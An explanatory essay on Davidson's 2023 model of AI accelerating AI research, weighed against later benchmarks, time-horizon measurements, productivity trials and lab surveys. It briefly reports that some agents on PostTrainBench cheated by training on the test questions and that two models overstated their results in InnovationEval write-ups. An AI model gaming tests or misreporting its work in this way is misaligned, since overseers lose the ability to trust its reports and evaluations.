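# Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI speeding up AI research, compared with later evidence

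## How the model works and what it predicted

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period when AI goes from doing a modest part of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Its length depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development, because the research that improves software and chips is itself cognitive work. The Full Takeoff Model simulates this process. Tom Davidson built it at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and published the results in June 2023 in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His median estimate was that about three years would separate AI that could take over 20% of the world's cognitive work from AI that could take over 100% of it. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can change the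 inputs and see how the forecast changes.

Davidson started from the "biological anchors" forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected when such a large training run (the long computation that produces an AI system) would become affordable, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. In her projection, all three follow fixed trends, each doubling every two or three years until it nears a ceiling. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that can do only part of human work. He also replaced the fixed trends in software and chips with progress that depends on research, done at first by people and increasingly by AI.

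### What counts as automation

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. For example, a plumber does a cognitive task when working out what is wrong with a boiler. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means a fifth of the tasks' total value, not a fifth of job titles.

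AI can "readily automate" a task if using AI for it would be profitable, an organisation that made it a priority could finish the engineering and workflow changes within a year, and there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task. This definition concerns what AI could do, and firms may take far longer to adopt it, so the milestone can pass with little change in the economic statistics.

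World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, from which Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary point to start timing from. Automating 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

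Progress towards these milestones runs on "effective compute", the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute has doubled. The quantity that matters is the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

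The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude. He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10³² operations for the 20% system and 10³⁶ for the complete one. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Takeoff time, the years between the two milestones, is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it.

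The evidence for the 10,000-fold gap is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ between people suggest only about 100-fold, but they treat ability as one scale, and AI may be far ahead of people at some tasks and very bad at others. A reviewer objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that several of these figures are lower bounds, so the estimate should lean towards the highest of them, whereas Davidson came close to averaging them. The reviewer seems right, and correcting this would widen the gap and slow the takeoff.

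### Round the loop

The simulation advances in small steps of time. At each step it does the following:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, and checks that there is enough computing power to replace the people doing them.
3. It puts AI to work on those tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, and moves the people to whatever tasks are left.
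4. It works out how much software, chips and economic output have grown as a result, and carries the new values back to the start.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the model's website, gives each of the three areas in the third step its own production function, a formula that calculates output from labour, equipment and effective compute.

Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more kinds of task, and it lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on the tasks it can already do. Better chips have the same two effects, but later, because they have to be manufactured first. A bigger economy leaves more money for training runs.

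Rising human investment also speeds up AI progress in the model. Davidson assumes a "wake-up", when governments and companies recognise AI's value and start to spend accordingly. He places this at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year by the arithmetic above. After wake-up, human effort in software research grows 25% a year instead of 20%, and effort in chip research 17% instead of 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based such rates on precedents like American defence and space research after the Second World War, and in his full-length *Takeoff speeds report* he calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

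At low levels of automation, this human investment contributes more than AI does. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, AI becomes the larger source of growth in research effort once it does about 25% of the tasks in software or chip research. For spending on computation, the threshold is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both figures somewhat. So on Davidson's assumptions, the early part of the loop should look much like an ordinary investment boom.

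### From automated tasks to research output

When AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a research field, the people who did those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work. If AI raises output on its own tasks by the same factor and no more, the field's total output also rises by that factor.

AI can do more than keep pace, because a company can run far more copies of an AI than it ever had researchers. The value of this surplus depends on how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Extra code, for example, is little use to a team waiting for someone to decide which experiment to run. Economists express this with a number called ρ (rho). In Davidson's formula, even unlimited AI work on the automated tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1−x) to the power of 1 − 1/ρ. His best guess of ρ = −0.5 makes that power 3. At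 ρ = −1 it would be 2, and as ρ becomes more negative the power falls towards 1, where surplus AI work adds nothing because the human tasks limit output.

| Share of tasks AI does | Lower figure, 1/(1−x) | Upper figure, 1/(1−x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The choice of ρ hardly matters at 20%, but at 75% the two figures differ by a factor of sixteen. The evidence for ρ comes from parts of the economy that are only loosely related to AI research.

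Good ideas get harder to find, so more research does not bring proportionally faster progress. Davidson uses a standard economic model of this, in which each doubling of cumulative research yields a fixed number of doublings in efficiency. For chips, he uses about 5 doublings. Between 2006 and 2022, the computation a dollar buys on graphics processors grew about 28% a year while cumulative research spending grew 5.4% a year, a ratio of 5.2.

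For software, Davidson uses a ratio of 1.25, based on weaker data. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms had grown 52% a year while research effort in computer vision had grown 20%, a ratio of about 2.5. He halved it because researchers get quick feedback on an established image test, and he expected them to be slower to improve the efficiency of something nobody had yet built. Keeping the 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years.

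The model also includes a penalty for adding researchers in parallel. Twice as many people working at once make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, this penalty ranked third among the inputs that affect takeoff time, after the training requirement for full automation and the effective compute gap.

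### An example: half of software research

With human effort alone after wake-up, the stock of past research grows 25% a year. Software efficiency grows 1.25 times as fast, at 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years. (These are continuous growth rates, so they compound to slightly more over a full year.) Automating half the tasks in software research multiplies research work by between two and eight. If research work doubles, the stock grows 50% a year and software efficiency doubles in 1.1 years. If it rises eightfold, software efficiency doubles in a little over three months. Both results leave out the parallel penalty and any shortage of computing power for experiments.

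Neither pace lasts. If the existing stock of research is counted as 100 units, people were adding 25 units a year and automation raises this to 50. If human effort then keeps growing as before but AI stays stuck at half the tasks, the yearly addition doubles again to 100 units in just under three years, while the stock triples to 300. The stock's growth therefore slows from 50% to 33% a year, and the software doubling time lengthens to 1.7 years. In the eightfold case, the doubling time lengthens from three months to about fifteen over the same period. Both doubling times drift back towards 2.2 years. Davidson notes that his formula gives only the short-term boost.

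A fixed level of automation therefore gives a head start, equal to a little under three years of progress in the doubling case. For the acceleration to last, the share of tasks automated or the amount of AI work on each automated task must keep rising. Both rise in the simulation because faster progress in software and chips increases effective compute.

When AI does all the tasks, better software directly increases the number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the stock of research. If the returns to research are above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled by then, and the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of the stock takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes less than a year. Each later doubling is faster still, even with no new chips. If returns are below 1, each doubling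 takes longer than the last and progress slows. Davidson used a value of 1.25, just above that threshold, and the range he sampled in the simulations, 0.8 to 5, includes values on both sides of it.

Physical resources still limit the gains from AI. Some chip research tasks need laboratory equipment that more thinking cannot replace. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up chip research about 100 times but raise economic output only about sixfold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Even a lab with a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and Davidson allows that this could hold back software progress.

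### The forecasts

The simplest version of the calculation leaves out AI's own contribution. Companies cross about one of the four orders of magnitude by putting a larger fraction of the world's chips into a single training run. They cross the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. The full model has more bottlenecks, and without automation, takeoff lasts about 12 years. Including automation shortens that to about 5 years, so the feedback loop makes takeoff roughly two and a half times as fast.

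Epoch AI then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges Davidson thought reasonable. The first two columns below come from the runs that reached full automation before 2100. The other two show Davidson's own probabilities after he adjusted for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI R&D tasks | Davidson, whole economy | Davidson, AI R&D tasks |
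|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years | 25 years |

Takeoff lasts longer for AI R&D tasks than for tasks in the whole economy, even though Davidson expects AI R&D tasks to be somewhat easier to automate. This is because the measurement for AI R&D tasks starts earlier, while people still do most of the research. The measurement for the whole economy starts when AI can do 20% of all tasks. By then, AI may already do 40% or more of the tasks in AI research, so progress is fast from the start.

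The median date for AI that could readily automate every cognitive task was 2043. The 10th percentile was 2029.6, and more than a tenth of the runs did not reach this level by 2100. These dates depend heavily on the training requirement, which Davidson took from Cotra. When he replaced its median of about 10³⁶ operations with 10³¹, which some forecasters preferred, the median date moved to 2033.7 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

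For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI capable of 20% of the work arrives earlier and has longer to help with the rest.

Davidson also guessed that less than a year would pass between AI that matches human professionals at everything and AI that far surpasses them, unless people chose to slow down.

### What the model leaves out

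Davidson listed the model's weak points himself. It includes no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work, or while people move from automated tasks to new ones. He expected delays to be short inside AI research, which has no customers to reassure and fewer regulations, but he still lengthened his own forecast by about 30% to account for delays and for practical work such as gathering data. The model also leaves out data and the practice environments in which AI systems learn. If these environments are slow to build, takeoff is slower, however many chips there are. Investors' incentives are also left out, so the model uses "wake-up" as a substitute.

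The model also assumes smooth progress, but a sudden jump could carry AI across even a wide gap in months. Davidson put the chance of a large jump around the human range at about 6%. Mostly for this reason, he added about ten percentage points to his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. The reviewer was more worried, and would not have been shocked if a new trick, like prompting a model to reason in steps, had taken AI the rest of the way within a few years.

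The same reviewer thought it would be useful to run the model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and to pick out its earliest surprising predictions so that people could check them. A forecast of full automation in 2043 is no help with that. The loop itself is easier to check, because it consists of three links and each can fail while the others hold:

- From capability to share of tasks. As effective compute grows, AI has to become able to do a rising share of the real work of AI research, with less than a year of rearrangement. Good scores on tests that resemble the work are weaker evidence.
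- From share of tasks to research output. When AI does a share x of the work, output should rise by at least 1/(1−x). A smaller rise would mean that people lose time checking and repairing what AI produces, or that they were waiting for something else all along, such as chips for experiments.
- From research output to faster progress. Extra research has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the result should show up as software and chips that improve faster than before. This is the hardest link to isolate, because bigger budgets also raise effective compute, and AI progress can speed up with no help from AI at all.

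## How much AI research work AI systems can do

The first link depends on the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can readily automate, which nobody measures. Measuring it would require trying AI on everything that laboratories pay AI researchers to do, and counting the costs. The available tests are narrower. Most give AI a problem that a person has already defined and compare its result with what skilled people achieve.

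### Research engineering against the clock

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the RE-Bench benchmark in November 2024. It has seven research-engineering problems, each with a computer, a mediocre starting solution and a program that scores improvements. One problem is to speed up a low-level program for graphics chips, and another is to predict from small experiments which settings will suit a much larger training run. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. It scaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1, and scores can exceed 1.

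With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With a total of 32 hours, split across separate attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times faster than people did, so they took an early lead, but they gained less from extra time.

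Those agents ran on models from 2024, and the human advantage has since mostly disappeared. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted its coding and optimisation tasks. One of METR's newer tests is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its strong result on this test. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D.

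AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where agents train a raw language model further to improve its scores on standard tests. The newsletter Import AI reported in early 2026 that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, against 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions trained by their makers. The makers' versions are a hard comparison because whole teams worked on them. The best score was rising fast, though, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions.

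### Time horizons

In March 2025 METR began measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they could complete. It combined RE-Bench with other software tasks, and the collection later grew to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took.

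METR then fits a curve for each AI system:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α reflects the system's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For example, if doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

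The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, when the horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast Davidson had built on, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This suggests Cotra's original guess was close, though the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

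Davidson's 2023 report uses Cotra's term "horizon length", which means something different from METR's time horizon. Horizon length is the average amount of experience, measured in the model's own working time, needed to tell whether a change during training improved the model. It is used to estimate how much compute training requires. In Cotra's formula, a horizon length of an hour requires 3,600 times as much compute as a horizon length of a second. METR's time horizon describes what a finished system can do. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word has a very short horizon length but can still have a time horizon of many hours.

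### Disputes over the horizons

Critics' most serious complaint is that each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer, which little real research has. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares models' 80% horizons, as estimated from benchmark scores, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies. He reports that the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

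METR had answered an earlier form of this complaint in 2025. It graded its own tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate on them. It also found exponential growth on benchmarks from other fields. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that many of those benchmarks rely on guesses of how long the tasks take people, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them.

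Naam also disputes the rate, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. This is a serious but not decisive objection to extrapolating the trend to real research. Employees who find that AI handles easy tasks may start giving it harder ones of the same length, which would hold the internal figure down. Still, the gap is more than thirtyfold, so the 27 hours should not be read as 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

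The shortage of long tasks is a more technical problem. METR's (2026) enlarged collection, released in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the original tasks. By February even the larger collection was nearly too easy for the best models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Long tasks are few because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

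With so little data on the longest tasks, forecasts depend more on the choice of curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares four growth curves that fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's new tasks reduce the shortage of data, but they cannot settle which curve is right.

The human times are also uncertain, but this affects the trend much less than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them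 by 28% to 47%.

If METR overstates every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time does not change because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

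Nguyen and Fithian add that tenfold increases in the time horizon are not all equally hard. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the increase from there to an hour was less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. The recent gains are above the 2-to-30-minute range.

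### Choosing experiments and having ideas

This evidence mostly measures how well AI carries out defined tasks. Researchers also decide what to try next and what a result means, a skill they call "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from programming by having the model under test design the experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. It uses eight unpublished AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

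The taste score measures efficiency, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the computation scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost, while GPT-4 scored 0.03. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result regardless of the computation used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching the result an expert would reach. That still helps a laboratory short of chips for experiments a great deal, because it can do more with the chips it has.

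Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

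None of the models' 540 final submissions had a component that did not already exist in the literature. The best mostly combined published methods. But none of the human experts' submissions contained an invention either, so this result is better evidence of what people can do in 40 hours of chip time than of a difference between people and AI.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which asked models to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The standard is high because Epoch picked a published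 success, and the comparison excludes the many human ideas that failed. Even so, AI would have to match good published methods to take over this part of research.

METR's November report included tasks with no automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. It also says that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those verdicts are hard to reconcile, but they suggest progress from a low base. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

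These results differ mainly because some tasks give a model faster and clearer feedback than others. TasteVal returns a score after every experiment. InnovationEval also had a measurable result, but the useful ideas were far from the obvious ones. A test design gets no score until an expert reads it. AI companies train their models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. This helps explain why models are strongest on tasks with answers a computer can check. In June, METR (2026) saw the same weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

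### From task length to share of tasks

Suppose the 27-hour figure were exactly right for real research. It still would not give the share of tasks that the model needs.

One reason is that Davidson's test requires AI to be profitable, and whether a system that succeeds half the time is profitable depends partly on how easily its work can be checked. If a program can check the work in seconds, a laboratory can try again, and three independent attempts at even odds give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If an expert needs two days to discover that a two-day analysis is wrong, the AI has saved no time. Work that nobody checks needs far higher reliability. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, a system with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These figures are rough because,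 as METR (2026) acknowledges, its curve has too few parameters to fit the high and low ends separately.

Task length is also a poor guide to value. A senior researcher who takes ten minutes to cancel a training run that was going to fail may save more money than an engineer earns in a month. Unlike Davidson's model, METR's task collection doesn't weight tasks by pay.

Writing code and running well-defined experiments must account for more than a fifth of what laboratories pay researchers to do, and AI is now good at both. AI has therefore probably passed the 20% mark for AI R&D, the point from which Davidson times the automation of those tasks. These tests provide no evidence that the share is near 100%, but it could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

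The tasks that AI cannot do may also hold back the rest, as they do in Davidson's formula. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* raises the same possibility for OpenAI's research. A time horizon measured on tasks that AI does alone does not measure how much this slows a team. METR says researchers would need much richer data to measure that, such as screen recordings of people working with AI.

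## How much faster AI makes programmers and researchers

By Davidson's formula, AI that does a fifth of the work in AI research should raise research output by at least a quarter. The cleanest test of whether AI raises output is to take tasks people already planned to do and randomly decide which ones they may use AI for. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and found that the programmers were slower with AI.

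### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, for which METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

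Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller changes. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on it.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their times by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom METR paid for accurate forecasts, had predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

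Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

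- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have.

The researchers found evidence against some obvious objections, such as that developers cheated or used outdated models. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out, but developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others. The trial was too small to test each possible cause properly.

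Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, since AI might well speed up work on a new project or on unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would have counted many of those attempts as successes.

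The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools were not yet speeding up expert programmers on projects they knew well. It is hardly evidence against Davidson's model, which predicts little gain by 2025 because, in the median simulation, AI passes the 20% mark for AI R&D only a few years before full automation in 2043. However, the model counts only profitable uses of AI, so it leaves out cases like those in the trial, where AI slowed developers down without their noticing. Their mistake also makes much of the later evidence harder to trust, because it consists of people's own estimates.

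### The repeat, and the tasks it missed

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time per task (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so neither result establishes a speed-up by itself.

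METR nevertheless thinks AI was speeding developers up by then, and that these figures understate the gain. Many developers had come to rely on AI agents, and some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without them. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

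Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Without AI, all nine would take 36 hours. With AI, they take 16.4 hours, a saving of 54%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Other problems made the data noisier. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. The argument about the direction of the bias is convincing, but the size of the bias is unknown because the trial lacks data on the people and tasks that AI helps most.

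The 54% in the example could also be too high. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours doing the long task by hand, AI made the task quick enough to be worth doing, and the benefit is the value of the finished task rather than 18 hours of saved work.

### Speed and value

A researcher who works 40 hours a week might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of 20, and spend the other 39 hours working as before. Without AI, the same work would have taken 59 hours, so AI made the researcher about one and a half times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only an hour of the researcher's time, the week's work is no more valuable than it would have been without AI. Davidson's second link concerns the value of the work, because extra work helps a laboratory only if the laboratory needs it.

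METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. One asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

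METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, about when AI was slowing down the developers in that trial, who believed it was speeding them up. The respondents may have made the same mistake, though the two groups did different work.

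The 2025 developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated value by as much, the true gain would be roughly 0.9 to 1.3 times. This correction may be too large, because people have had another year to learn what AI is good for. METR considers the reported averages plausible but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought about the question for longer.

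### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier these figures had been 28% and 20%. They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug code they had not written.

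By March 2026 the reported gains were much larger. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work, such as dashboards, that they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

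Small surveys of this kind have also served as major evidence in safety decisions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Why the share of code is not a speed-up

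*When AI builds itself* also reports counts of merged code, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its main code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

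The 80% is even less informative. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now does all of it instantly, the researcher can finish the same work at most twice as fast. Time spent reading and correcting the code reduces the gain further. AI's share of the code can also rise without any gain, when AI writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, pointed out in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that nobody knows how to convert the share of code into a speed-up for engineers. It guessed that even 90% would less than double productivity.

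Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to get further with the eightfold figure. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa finds that this result barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code and other work had to rise in fixed proportion, researchers could at most double their code before other work limited them, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much.

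The same reasoning applies to ρ, the parameter in Davidson's model for how much human tasks limit output. Kwa argues that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold. Together these imply that ρ is no lower than about −1, which is consistent with Davidson's best guess of −0.5. Kwa's evidence is closer to AI research than the economic data Davidson had to use, but the argument holds only if lines of code are a useful measure of coding output.

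Writing more lines of code may not mean getting proportionally more done. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping most with unimportant code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code of little use, or writing it because they enjoy it. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt this, so 2.5 looks nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

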